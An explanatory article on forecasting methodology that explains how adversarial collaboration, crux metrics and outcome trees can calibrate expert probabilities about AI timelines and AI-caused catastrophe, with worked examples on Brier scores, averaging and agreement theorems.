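# Adversarial Collaboration and Outcome Trees as Methods for Calibrating Expert Forecasts of AI Timelines and Catastrophe

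## Expert probabilities, calibration and the two methods

Adversarial collaboration and outcome trees are methods for improving judgments on disputed questions. In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views state each other's position fairly and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. An outcome tree is a branching list of possible events with a probability on each branch. Researchers have applied both to artificial intelligence (AI), where experts disagree about when AI systems will be able to do most of the work people do and whether such systems will cause a catastrophe.

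Expert probabilities of catastrophe vary very widely. In a 2023 project that brought two opposed groups together, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, more than a hundred times the sceptical group's 0.12%. Both groups were well informed, and there is no outcome yet against which to score either of them.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

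Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as the probabilities they state imply. For example, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so if someone gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, that is only weak evidence against them.

Discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, is a separate skill from calibration. The Brier score reflects both. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Suppose three forecasters answer the same ten questions, and five of the ten events happen.

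| Forecaster | Forecasts | Sum of squared errors | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% on all ten | 10 × 0.25 = 2.50 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% on five events, of which four happen; 20% on the other five, of which one happens | 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.60 | 0.16 |
| Chloe | 100% where Ben says 80%; 0% where Ben says 20% | 8 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2.00 | 0.20 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts give no hint which five events will happen. Ben is equally well calibrated and far more informative. Chloe is badly calibrated, because the events she calls certain happen only four times in five, but she still beats Ana because she sorts the questions as well as Ben does. Similarly, an expert could be well calibrated about technological dangers by giving each one the same low historical rate, but those forecasts would not help identify the dangerous one.

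The strongest evidence that some people forecast better than others comes from tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored in the 2010s. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) describe how the organisers chose questions that would resolve soon and that their question writers thought between 10% and 90% likely, such as whether the Assad regime would collapse in 2013. Over four years and more than 400 questions, the winning programme's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its comparison groups, which included a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information. The programme popularised the term "superforecaster", meaning a generalist with a record of high accuracy in such tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within two years. Much of superforecasters' advantage is in discrimination, the ability to distinguish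 events that will happen from those that will not. On the rough curves that Tetlock and colleagues draw, a superforecaster who catches half of the events that happen also raises false alarms on 16% of those that do not, compared with 31% for an ordinary forecaster.

### Why rare and distant events resist scoring

None of this necessarily applies to a catastrophe with a probability of a few per cent or less. Tetlock and colleagues see sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their selection and training of forecasters to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and they add that nobody had tested how rare events must be before the benefit disappears.

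If a hundred independent dangers each have a true probability of 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of them comes about. In that case, a forecaster who gave each danger 0.1% would score better than one who gave each 1%, despite being wrong by a factor of ten. Even over a very long run, this error would add less than 0.0001 to the forecaster's average Brier score. Logarithmic scoring rules penalise such errors much more heavily, but only once some of the rare events happen. Forecasts of human extinction can be tested against only one run of history, and nobody would be left to score them if extinction occurred.

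Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the questions most useful to policymakers may take decades to resolve, by which time it may be too late to act, while questions that resolve quickly are often of doubtful relevance. They also want forecasters to practise on probabilities below 1% before anyone relies on their answers. In a forum post, *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the organisers of a tournament on existential risk say that people usually treat a very small probability as zero, but overweight it once someone asks them to think about it. A method that makes experts dwell on an unlikely danger might therefore raise their estimates without giving them any new information.

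When outcomes are not yet known, researchers can measure agreement between forecasters instead. Karger and colleagues propose a careful version of this, in which teams of highly accurate forecasters predict the median answer of another such team and learn within days how close they came. They class the result as a silver standard, an imperfect proxy for accuracy that must be validated against real outcomes. Their caution is warranted because experts can converge without becoming accurate. Suppose two experts begin at 20% and 2%, talk for a month and settle on 10%. If all the available evidence supports something like 1%, both are still far too high, and the one who began at 2% is now further off. The gap may have closed because one expert knew a fact that the other did not, but it may also have closed because one was more senior or argued better, or because the other was tired of the subject.

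### Adversarial collaboration

Adversarial collaboration began with a disagreement between Daniel Kahneman and his wife, Anne Treisman, both psychologists, about the role of attention in an effect in visual perception. *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman's lecture for the website Edge, describes how they tried to settle it by experiment. Kahneman would design a study, get Treisman to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory, and then obtain that result. Within minutes she would find a convincing reason why it fitted her theory after all. He did the same when a test she had designed went against his theory. Kahneman called this a gain of 15 IQ points. His explanation is that people reason forwards from a theory to its consequences, so they seldom foresee the small amendment that would rescue it. Once they know the result, they can work backwards and find the amendment easily.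 The paper took eight more years, and neither of them changed their mind.

Kahneman kept the idea of joint research, mainly because he detested the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) presented it as a new method and included a protocol for it. An *Erratum* (2001) soon corrected the claim to novelty, after Edwin Locke wrote to say that he, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had done something similar in a 1988 study of goal setting.

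The 2001 dispute concerned an error that Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found in the early 1980s. They told people about a woman named Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most people judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman and Tversky held that people were judging by how closely Linda resembled a type. They later found the same error when they asked separate groups how many women like Linda fitted each description. Ralph Hertwig, of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, suspected that the word "and" caused the error. "And" can join two groups, as in "we invited friends and colleagues", so participants might have been counting all the women who were either bank tellers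 or feminists.

Hertwig proposed a wording without this ambiguity, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", and predicted that the error would vanish. Kahneman accepted the wording but predicted that the error would remain. Both expected no error with "bank tellers who are" feminists. Barbara Mellers, whom both trusted, arbitrated and collected the data. A separate group of students judged each description, and the experiments varied the number of filler items, which are unrelated categories, such as high school teachers, that the students also judged. The table gives the average estimates out of 100 women like Linda. The error is present where the average for a combined description is clearly higher than the average for "bank tellers" alone.

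| Description | Experiment 1: one filler item | Experiment 2: no filler items | Experiment 3: five filler items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Combined with "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Combined with "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Combined with "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

Experiment 1 confirmed Kahneman's prediction for the wording "and are" but contradicted both men's predictions for "who are". It also found no error for a second character, James. Hertwig blamed the filler item and asked for a study without one, and his predictions held in Experiment 2. Kahneman then argued that people tend to analyse the wording of a description when they see it alone, but judge by type when they compare it with others. He asked for more filler items and a ranking task. In Experiment 3 the error returned, this time for both Linda and James.

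They stopped there because they had agreed on only one extra study each. Kahneman thought Experiments 1 and 3 had refuted the ambiguity explanation, but admitted that Experiment 2 had completely surprised him. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one factor. But he pointed out that between Experiments 2 and 3 the estimate for bank tellers had dropped by a third while the one for "and are" had barely changed, so a researcher could make the error appear or disappear by choosing different fillers. Their joint paper says they had not agreed at the start, "nor do they agree now". Twenty years later, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar et al., 2021) retested the "and" and "and are" wordings in a replication with 1,032 participants. FORRT's atlas of replications records the outcome as mixed: the error appeared for Linda but not for James,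 and there was no support for the ambiguity explanation. That lack of support favours Kahneman on the original point of dispute.

The protocol reflects problems that arose along the way. Before data collection, the participants name results that would change their minds at least somewhat, and say how they would interpret results they do not expect. The arbiter records these statements because people later disagree about what they predicted. Everyone accepts beforehand that the first study will be inconclusive and that each side may propose another. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one party if the other refuses to cooperate. If the two sides still disagree at the end, each writes its own discussion, to a length fixed in advance.

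A later adversarial collaboration ended in a joint conclusion. In 2010, Kahneman and Angus Deaton had reported, from some 450,000 responses to yes-or-no survey questions, that happiness rises with income and levels off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth had asked 33,391 employed adults, through their smartphones, to rate how they felt at that moment, and found that average happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000. In *Income and emotional well-being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) started from the premise that both results were valid and looked for the levelling-off in Killingsworth's data. They found it only among the least happy 15% to 20%. Happiness kept rising steadily in the middle of the distribution, and at the top it rose faster above $100,000 than below. The 2010 questions distinguished unhappy people from the rest but not fairly happy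 people from very happy ones, so Kahneman and Deaton had in effect measured unhappiness. The three collaborators said they had been lucky to get such a neat fit.

Rohrer and Wenz (2024), who were not part of the collaboration, object in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions* that the analysis does not adjust for other differences between richer and poorer people, and that the statistical technique describes the shape of a distribution rather than what happens to any particular group, such as the unhappy. If they are right, two adversaries and a trusted arbiter signed a claim about "the unhappy group" that their method could not support. Because adversaries check each other where they disagree, they can miss an assumption they share.

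Kahneman himself expected little persuasion. In the lecture, he said that people "simply don't change their minds about anything that matters", and he predicted that participants would, in good faith, go back on promises to accept a critical test. He valued adversarial collaboration for improving manners, producing experiments that neither side would have designed alone, and letting onlookers see which side could defend its theory only with excuses. A survey of participants mostly supports his prediction. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) heard from 29 scholars in 13 projects. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said that it was complicated. No one said that the results favoured the opponent, and the authors knew of no collaboration in which one side had openly admitted thorough defeat. These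 are self-reports from projects that were published or close to it, so the true rate of belief change may well be lower. A more encouraging case is *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which used language models to organise rival claims and draft experiments on why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The two camps' confidence in the key hypotheses converged once they saw the results, but the study did not compare the AI-assisted procedure with the ordinary one.

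Whether adversarial collaboration resolves a dispute depends largely on the kind of disagreement. The income dispute was resolved because both sides accepted the same data and the same way of measuring happiness. Kahneman and Gary Klein, an admirer of expert intuition, agreed after a long collaboration on the conditions under which intuition deserves trust, but neither changed his basic sympathies. Kahneman attributed much of the disagreement that remained in such disputes to taste. He took seriously only the experimental designs he preferred, and found that he was "unreasonably stubborn" about it.

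Adversarial collaboration depends on both sides choosing a test they can run, but no such test exists for a dispute about AI and the year 2100. The forum post *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* lists this as one way its proposal could fail, since the arguments on both sides might rest on thought experiments with little empirical grounding. The usual substitute is a crux, a nearer-term question whose answer would change someone's probability for the long-run one. The tournament organisers' post proposed that adversaries agree on such questions beforehand. A crux can resolve within a few years, but its bearing on 2100 is a matter of judgment, so anyone who dislikes the answer can explain it away, as Kahneman described in his remark about people gaining 15 IQ points.

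### Outcome trees

An outcome tree attacks the problem from another side, by splitting one hard probability into several that may be easier to judge. Each branch carries a probability that is conditional on the branches before it. Suppose a forecaster distinguishes three cases: advanced AI arrives before 2050 (50%), it arrives between 2050 and 2100 (30%), or it does not arrive by 2100 (20%). She then puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 4% in the early case, 1% in the later one and zero if advanced AI never arrives. Her overall probability is

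0.50 × 0.04 + 0.30 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.023, or 2.3%.

A colleague might accept all three of her timing estimates but give 0.2% and 0.1% where she gives 4% and 1%, for a total of 0.13%. Their totals differ by a factor of about 18, but the reason is not visible from the totals alone. The tree shows that the two agree about timelines, so a new result on the speed of AI progress would do little to reduce their disagreement. It does not show which of them is right, because the arithmetic is correct for both.

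The branches of an outcome tree must be mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, because a route to catastrophe that nobody thought of is implicitly given a probability of zero. Karger and colleagues note that a tree that follows events through time also needs assumptions about their order, unlike a simple cluster of warning signs.

Unlike an outcome tree, a decision tree also contains points at which somebody chooses. A government using a decision tree to decide whether to license the largest AI training runs would not put a probability on its own choice. It would assign values to the possible outcomes, calculate the expected result of licensing and of not licensing, and take the better option. In an outcome tree, the licensing law is an event with perhaps a 40% chance of passing. A forecaster's 2.3% therefore already includes a guess about what governments and companies will do to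 prevent the catastrophe, and two people who agree entirely about the technology may still disagree about that guess.

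## Theory: when argument or an outcome tree can reduce error

Experts who argue for a month, or who split a question into branches, may learn nothing that at least one of them didn't already know. If their forecasts improve anyway, the procedure helped them make better use of what they knew. Probability theory shows when that can happen. The benchmark for both methods is averaging the forecasts people already have, which takes much less work.

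### Averaging as the benchmark

For any set of forecasts on a yes-or-no question,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts.

Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. Each forecast lies 0.3 from their mean of 0.5, so the variance is 0.09. The mean has a squared error of 0.34 − 0.09 = 0.25.

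The proof starts by writing each forecaster's error as the average forecast's error plus that forecaster's difference from the average. When this sum is squared and averaged over the forecasters, the cross term is zero because the differences above and below the average cancel. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) credits the identity to Krogh and Vedelsby's 1994 work on neural networks. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves that it also holds when some forecasters count for more than others.

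Because variance cannot be negative, the squared error of the average forecast is never larger than the members' average squared error. But the average can easily do worse than the best member, and diversity is not an advantage in itself. Two forecasters who both said 0.6 would have zero variance, yet their squared error of 0.16 is lower than the 0.25 above. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses how little the identity guarantees, and *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) criticizes the popular inference that a more diverse group must be more accurate. Diversity often rises because some members' errors have grown. In one example from the 2023 paper, diversity rises from 0.04 to 0.14 while the group's squared error becomes more than forty times larger.

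The identity also affects how to read studies of discussion. Suppose the forecasters at 0.2 and 0.8 talk and both settle on 0.5. Their average squared error has fallen from 0.34 to 0.25, but the group's mean has not moved. Averaging their original forecasts would have done equally well without the discussion. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) gives the general relation, in which the change in average individual error equals the change in the group's error plus the change in variance. A study that finds people more accurate after talking may therefore have found only that they moved closer together. To beat simple averaging, the discussion has to move the average towards the truth. If both forecasters had settled on 0.7, their squared error would have been 0.09.

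### Bracketing and shared errors

Averaging two estimates works best when one is too high and the other too low, which Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, call bracketing. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, illustrate it with a quantity whose true value is 100. If two judges say 110 and 120, their average of 115 is off by 15. This is also their average error, so averaging is no better, on average, than picking one estimate at random. If they say 110 and 80, their errors are still 10 and 20, but their average of 95 is off by only 5.

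Herzog and Hertwig also work out when people should average their own estimate with another one. If both estimates are on the same side of the truth, averaging helps only if the other estimate is more accurate. If they are on opposite sides, averaging helps as long as the other estimate is less than three times as far off. Opponents are therefore worth listening to even when they are considerably less accurate, provided that they err in the opposite direction. That may not happen often. When Herzog and Hertwig's students guessed the dates of historical events, two different students' guesses fell on opposite sides of the true date only 17.6% of the time.

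Probabilities complicate the idea because the outcome is always 0 or 1, at one end of the scale, and two forecasts can never lie on either side of it. In absolute terms, averaging 0.2 and 0.8 gains nothing when the event happens: the errors are 0.8 and 0.2, their mean is 0.5, and the average forecast is also off by 0.5. The gain in the Brier score comes entirely from squaring, which penalises one large error more than two moderate ones. To say that two probabilities bracket the truth, one has to compare them with the true chance of the event, meaning the probability that all the available evidence supports. If that chance is q, a forecast of p has an expected squared error of

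(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

No forecaster can change the second term. Averaging two forecasts can reduce the first term below what either forecaster achieves alone, but only if q lies between the two forecasts.

The medians of 20% and 0.12% from the 2023 project on AI risk average about 10%. If the true chance of catastrophe were 8%, this average would be closer than either median. If it were 1%, it would still lie between the medians, but the sceptics would be off by less than one percentage point and the average by nine. If it were 0.05%, both groups would be too high and the sceptics would again be closer than the average. A single outcome in 2100 could not distinguish these cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to count how many events happen across many questions on which one group says about 20% and the other about 0.1%.

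Most of the gain from averaging disappears when forecasters share their errors. Suppose each forecaster's error has variance s², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The average of n forecasters then has an error variance of

s² × [r + (1 − r)/n].

Adding forecasters shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) conclude more generally that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of adding another can fall very quickly.

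Shared evidence causes a related problem. If ten experts have read the same influential paper and each knows one thing the others do not, averaging their forecasts gives the paper its full weight but each private fact only a tenth of its weight. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) points out that the simple mean can therefore be biased even in a large and skilled crowd.

Aitchison and colleagues measured how similarity among AI forecasters affects a team's accuracy. They took 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus and tested all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among five language models, with at most three from any one model. On their scale, a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0 and one with perfect foresight scores 100. The best team included Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best team without Grok 4 scored about 1.7 points lower, although Grok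 4 ranked only third on its own. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the best score by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. The sample is small and the differences have no confidence intervals, so the ranking is more reliable than the sizes of the differences. Human experts on AI who read the same papers may be similarly interchangeable, in which case a panel of twenty would provide far fewer than twenty independent opinions.

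### When talking can beat averaging

People who hold different evidence can do better than the average of their forecasts by sharing it. Suppose two analysts both start at 50%, and each then finds a clue that is four times as likely to appear if the event is coming as if it is not. Each moves to 80%, so their average is also 80%. If they found the same clue, 80% is right. But if the clues are independent, together they are sixteen times as likely to appear if the event is coming, and the correct probability is 16/17, or 94%. The average is then too low because it doesn't count the second clue as additional evidence. By talking, the analysts can find out whether their clues are independent, and they may rightly end up outside the range of the forecasts they held before talking.

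*The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) sets out a theory of averaging for judges with independent opinions and for judges with the same information. If judges' underlying opinions are independent, given whether the statement is true, the average becomes a better guide to the truth as more judges are added. With enough judges, a statement with an average above 50% is almost certainly true, even if the average is only 60%. If all the judges have the same information and differ only by random error, averaging removes that error but does not necessarily improve calibration. Earlier analyses cited in the paper broadly fit this theory. When people drew on their own knowledge, averages discriminated better as the number of people rose from 1 to 21. When everyone had the same information, averaging up to 60 people improved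 calibration but did little for discrimination.

Ariely and colleagues expect independence to be more common for unique events, because people then interpret the evidence in their own ways. The arrival of advanced AI is such an event. However, separate interpretations help only if their errors are independent, and members of one camp may have learned their interpretation from each other.

### What the agreement theorems imply

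If rational people exchanged everything relevant, they might have no disagreement left to average. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved a version of this for two people with the same prior, meaning the probabilities they would hold before seeing any evidence. If their current probabilities for some event are common knowledge (each knows the other's, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end), those probabilities must be equal, even if the two have seen quite different evidence. This is because another person's probability is itself evidence. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson describe it as a powerful summary of everything that person knows, in a passage from their paper *Are Disagreements Honest?* that Econlib quotes.

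Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) showed in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that two people with a common prior must eventually agree if they take turns stating their probabilities and each revises after hearing the other. The result assumes that each could have received only a finite number of different pieces of information.

For example, suppose someone draws a number from 1 to 9 and gets 1. Dana learns only whether the number is in the range 1 to 3, 4 to 6, or 7 to 9, so she knows it is between 1 and 3. Emil learns only whether it is in the range 1 to 4, in the range 5 to 8, or exactly 9, so he knows it is between 1 and 4. Each knows how the other receives information, and they discuss the probability that the number is 3 or 4.

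- Dana says 1/3. Emil can infer that her number is not between 7 and 9, but he knew that already, so he says 1/2.
- Dana can infer from his answer that the number is between 1 and 4. This is no news to her either, so she repeats 1/3.
- Emil now reasons that if the number were 4, Dana would have started with the range 4 to 6, and his answer of 1/2 would have told her that it was exactly 4. She would have switched to certainty. As she did not, the number cannot be 4, and he moves to 1/3.

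Emil changed his mind because Dana did not change hers. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such a conversation can last any chosen number of rounds, with both people repeating the same conflicting probabilities until the final round. So an exchange may, in principle, be making progress even if neither person's probability has changed yet.

They also showed that two people can agree on a different answer from the one they would have reached by pooling their evidence. Suppose Dana sees one coin toss and Emil sees another, and the question is whether the coins match. Whatever each of them sees, the probability of a match is 50%. They both say 50% and learn nothing, although telling each other what they saw would have settled the question. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* draws the same distinction between exchanging probabilities and pooling information. Forecasting panels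 can likewise reach agreement while leaving useful evidence unshared if a round of feedback consists only of other people's numbers.

These theorems need strong assumptions. Both people must start from the same prior, report honestly, reason without error about what the other's statements reveal, and trust the other to do the same. If two experts still disagree after a full exchange, at least one of these assumptions must be false.

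The common prior is probably the hardest assumption to accept for a subject like AI. It would have to cover both facts and every way of weighing evidence, such as how far to trust a long theoretical argument about machines that do not yet exist. A defender of the assumption can reply that different priors must have causes, such as different teachers or careers, and that people had the same prior before those influences. Even if this is true, it does little to help experts who cannot list the experiences that formed their judgment, let alone exchange them.

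The theorems do not guarantee that the agreed probability is accurate. Two people with the same poor prior can reason perfectly and still agree on a poor answer, and when two people with different priors disagree, one of them may already be close to the truth. A persistent dispute is a sign that repeating the arguments will probably not help, and that the parties need new evidence that both accept in advance as relevant.

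### Measuring how much a question matters

A crux is meant to provide such evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods and ran the 2023 project, measures a crux's strength in two ways. Value of information (VOI) is how much someone expects learning the answer to the crux to change their probability for the ultimate question, such as whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much learning the answer should change the gap between two people's probabilities.

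Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give the example of someone who puts the ultimate question at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of resolving "yes". She would move to 6.2% on a "yes" and to 29.7% on a "no". These numbers fit together because

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%.

Coherence, meaning consistency with the rules of probability, requires a person's present probability to equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she expects her probability to fall on average, she should lower it now. FRI asked participants only for their probability if a crux resolved "yes" and used this rule to calculate the "no" figure. The rule also exposes mistakes. Someone who is at 25%, gives a crux an 80% chance and says he would move to 35% on a "yes" would need a probability of −15% on a "no".

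The simplest measure of the crux's strength would be the expected change in percentage points. With a 20% chance she falls by 18.8 points and with an 80% chance she rises by 4.7, which makes about 7.5 points on average. FRI prefers a logarithmic measure because a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a move from p to x is

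KL(x, p) = x log(x/p) + (1 − x) log[(1 − x)/(1 − p)].

This is the improvement in logarithmic score that someone should expect from using x instead of p, if x is the right probability. VOI is the average of this quantity over the two possible answers to the crux. Using logarithms to base 10, which reproduce FRI's published figures, the divergence in the example is 0.054 for a "yes" and 0.0025 for a "no", so

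VOI = 0.20 × 0.054 + 0.80 × 0.0025 = 0.013.

A VOI figure like this is hard to interpret by itself, so FRI divides it by the VOI of a perfect question, one that would reveal whether the catastrophe happens (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). For someone who gives the catastrophe a 25% chance, the maximum VOI is 0.244, so this crux reaches about 5% of the maximum. Rosenberg and colleagues chose the example because it is as strong as the worried participants' best cruxes typically were.

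Coherence also limits how far a confident person can expect to move. McCaslin and colleagues describe someone who gives the ultimate question a probability of one in a million. That person can assign at most a one-in-a-thousand chance to ever learning something that raises the probability to 0.1%. By the same rule, someone at 0.12% can assign no more than a 0.6% chance to reaching 20%. A sceptic may therefore refuse to name a likely event that would make him seriously worried because his starting probability rules one out, not because he is stubborn.

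VOI is calculated entirely from one person's probabilities. A high VOI shows that she expects to learn a lot from the crux, but she could be badly wrong about what the answer would mean. Her forecasts will become more accurate only if she is roughly right about that.

The wording of conditional forecasts can also mislead. Rosenberg and colleagues note that a question can ask how an event would affect the risk if everything else stayed the same, or what a forecaster would believe after learning that the event had happened. A new AI law might itself reduce the danger, but its passage could suggest that something alarming had prompted legislators to act. The calculation above needs the second kind of answer, which most participants seem to have given, so a high VOI for a law does not show whether the forecaster thinks the law would work.

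### Why a crux must itself be in dispute

Learning the answer to an important question does not necessarily bring people together. Suppose that A and B are both coherent and give the crux the same probability, c. A will hold a₁ after a "yes" and a₀ after a "no", and B will hold b₁ or b₀. Their present probabilities are then

a = c × a₁ + (1 − c) × a₀ and b = c × b₁ + (1 − c) × b₀,

and subtracting one from the other gives

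a − b = c × (a₁ − b₁) + (1 − c) × (a₀ − b₀).

Their present difference is thus the weighted average of the two possible future differences. The size of an average can't exceed the average size of the numbers in it, so the expected gap after the crux resolves is at least as large as the gap today. The two gaps are equal if the same person has the higher forecast whichever way the crux resolves.

Rosenberg and colleagues' own illustrations show this neatly. Alongside the person at 25%, they describe a sceptic at 1% who gives his best crux a 20% chance and would move to 3.37% on a "yes" and 0.41% on a "no". For him this is a strong crux, worth over 9% of perfect knowledge. Suppose that both illustrations concern the same question. A "yes" would shrink the gap from 24 points to under 3, but a "no", which both consider four times as likely, would widen it to more than 29. The expected gap is

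0.20 × 2.83 + 0.80 × 29.29 = 24.0 points,

the same as before. Both people expect to learn a good deal, and neither has any reason to expect that they will end up closer.

FRI's formula for VOD does not use the gap in percentage points, so it needs a separate check. It defines the disagreement between two probabilities as the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions, which simplifies to

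D(p, q) = (p − q) × (log odds of p − log odds of q).

VOD is the current value of D minus its expected value once the crux has resolved. It has the same limit, in that it cannot be positive when two people give the crux the same probability. This is because D is convex, which means that averaging two pairs of probabilities never produces more disagreement than the pairs had on average. For the pair above, D is 0.36 now and 0.47 in expectation, so VOD is about −0.11. FRI's measure therefore classes the crux as divergent, meaning that resolving it is expected to increase their disagreement.

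The gap narrows in expectation only if the two people disagree about the crux itself. The next pair also starts at 25% and 1%.

| | A | B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate question now | 25% | 1% | 24 |
| Probability that the crux resolves "yes" | 80% | 10% | |
| Ultimate question after a "yes" | 28% | 5.5% | 22.5 |
| Ultimate question after a "no" | 13% | 0.5% | 12.5 |

A and B disagree about how likely the crux is, so calculating an expected gap requires choosing a probability between theirs. At the midpoint, 45%, the expected gap is 0.45 × 22.5 + 0.55 × 12.5 = 17 points. FRI instead takes the geometric mean of the two people's odds. A's odds are 4 to 1 and B's are 1 to 9, so the mean is 2 to 3, or 40%, and the expected gap is 16.5 points. The crux therefore removes less than a third of the disagreement when measured in percentage points, but about half on FRI's logarithmic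 scale, where the disagreement falls from 0.36 to 0.18.

Neither A nor B believes the compromise weight, so it is worth asking what each of them expects. Each is coherent and expects, on average, to stay put. But A thinks a "yes" is likely and therefore expects B to rise to an average of 4.5%. B thinks a "no" is likely and expects A to fall to 14.5%. Each foresees that the gap will narrow because the other person will move. The amount has a simple formula:

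expected movement of the other person = difference in crux probabilities × difference the crux makes to that person.

For B this is 0.70 × 5 points = 3.5 points, and for A it is 0.70 × 15 points = 10.5 points. If either factor is zero, neither person expects the other to move. But if the less worried person thought an ominous event more likely than the more worried person did, each would expect the gap to widen.

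Rosenberg and colleagues make a similar comparison. They calculate how much each camp expects the other to learn, and suggest that the two camps could bet on the difference. Unlike most of a dispute about 2100, such a bet could be scored within a few years.

They also give an example of an almost perfect crux. One person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%. Both think it would be 90% if AI causes an explosion in economic growth by 2030, and below 1% if it does not. They disagree about how likely such growth is, with the first giving it a 1% chance and the second 44%. Learning whether the growth occurred would therefore remove 99.3% of their disagreement. A question about arrival dates could not do the same for the two forecasters in the previous section, who agreed about timelines.

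These are averages over possible outcomes, and a single outcome can differ from them. The pair who agreed about their crux would still end up less than 3 points apart if the unlikely "yes" came. Examples of cruxes that happened to bring people closer together therefore prove little unless one also counts the cruxes that moved them further apart.

### How errors combine in an outcome tree

An outcome tree rests on two rules. The law of total probability, which produced the 2.3% in the previous section's example, adds up the branches B₁, B₂ and so on:

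P(U) = P(B₁) × P(U given B₁) + P(B₂) × P(U given B₂) + …

The chain rule gives the probability that several things all happen:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

A perfectly coherent forecaster would get the same total probability with or without a tree. A tree can reduce error only because real forecasters are inconsistent, or because they can judge the parts better than the whole.

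Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer analysed part of this problem in 1988. They treated each probability that a person states as an underlying judgment plus some random error, and asked when a total assembled from parts is less noisy than a direct answer. Take a tree with two branches, where p is the probability of the first branch and r₁ and r₀ are the chances of catastrophe in each. If all three estimates have small, independent errors of the same size as a direct estimate would have, then the variance of the total, compared with that of the direct estimate, is approximately

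(r₁ − r₀)² + p² + (1 − p)².

The tree is less noisy if this is below 1, which happens when (r₁ − r₀)² is smaller than 2p(1 − p). With p at 50% and conditional chances of 30% and 10%, the result is 0.54, so a typical error of 5 points in a direct estimate shrinks to about 3.7 points with the tree. With p at 10% and conditional chances of 80% and 10%, the result is 1.31, and the typical error grows from 5 points to about 5.7.

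The tree does well in the first case because the forecaster in effect averages two estimates of the danger, which cancels some of the random error. It does badly in the second case because the total depends heavily on p, so any error in p carries over into the total. A crux is valuable because its two answers lead to very different probabilities, but that difference also makes the total most sensitive to errors in p. Splitting on a crux helps only if the forecaster can judge the branch, or the conditional chances, more precisely than the original question.

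Bias does not cancel across branches the way noise does. If pessimism makes a forecaster overestimate the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points on every branch, the total is also 5 points too high, because the branch weights sum to one. The bias would be the same with fifty branches as with two.

In a chain, proportional errors multiply. If catastrophe requires six steps, each with a true conditional probability of 50%, its probability is 1.6%. Someone who says 60% at each step gets 4.7%, three times too high, although no single estimate looks unreasonable. A chain may still improve estimates of very small probabilities, which people find hard to judge directly. Suppose a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of ten. If the errors at the six steps are independent, the chain does better when each step is typically wrong by less than a factor of about 2.6. If the errors all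 run in the same direction, each must be below a factor of about 1.5.

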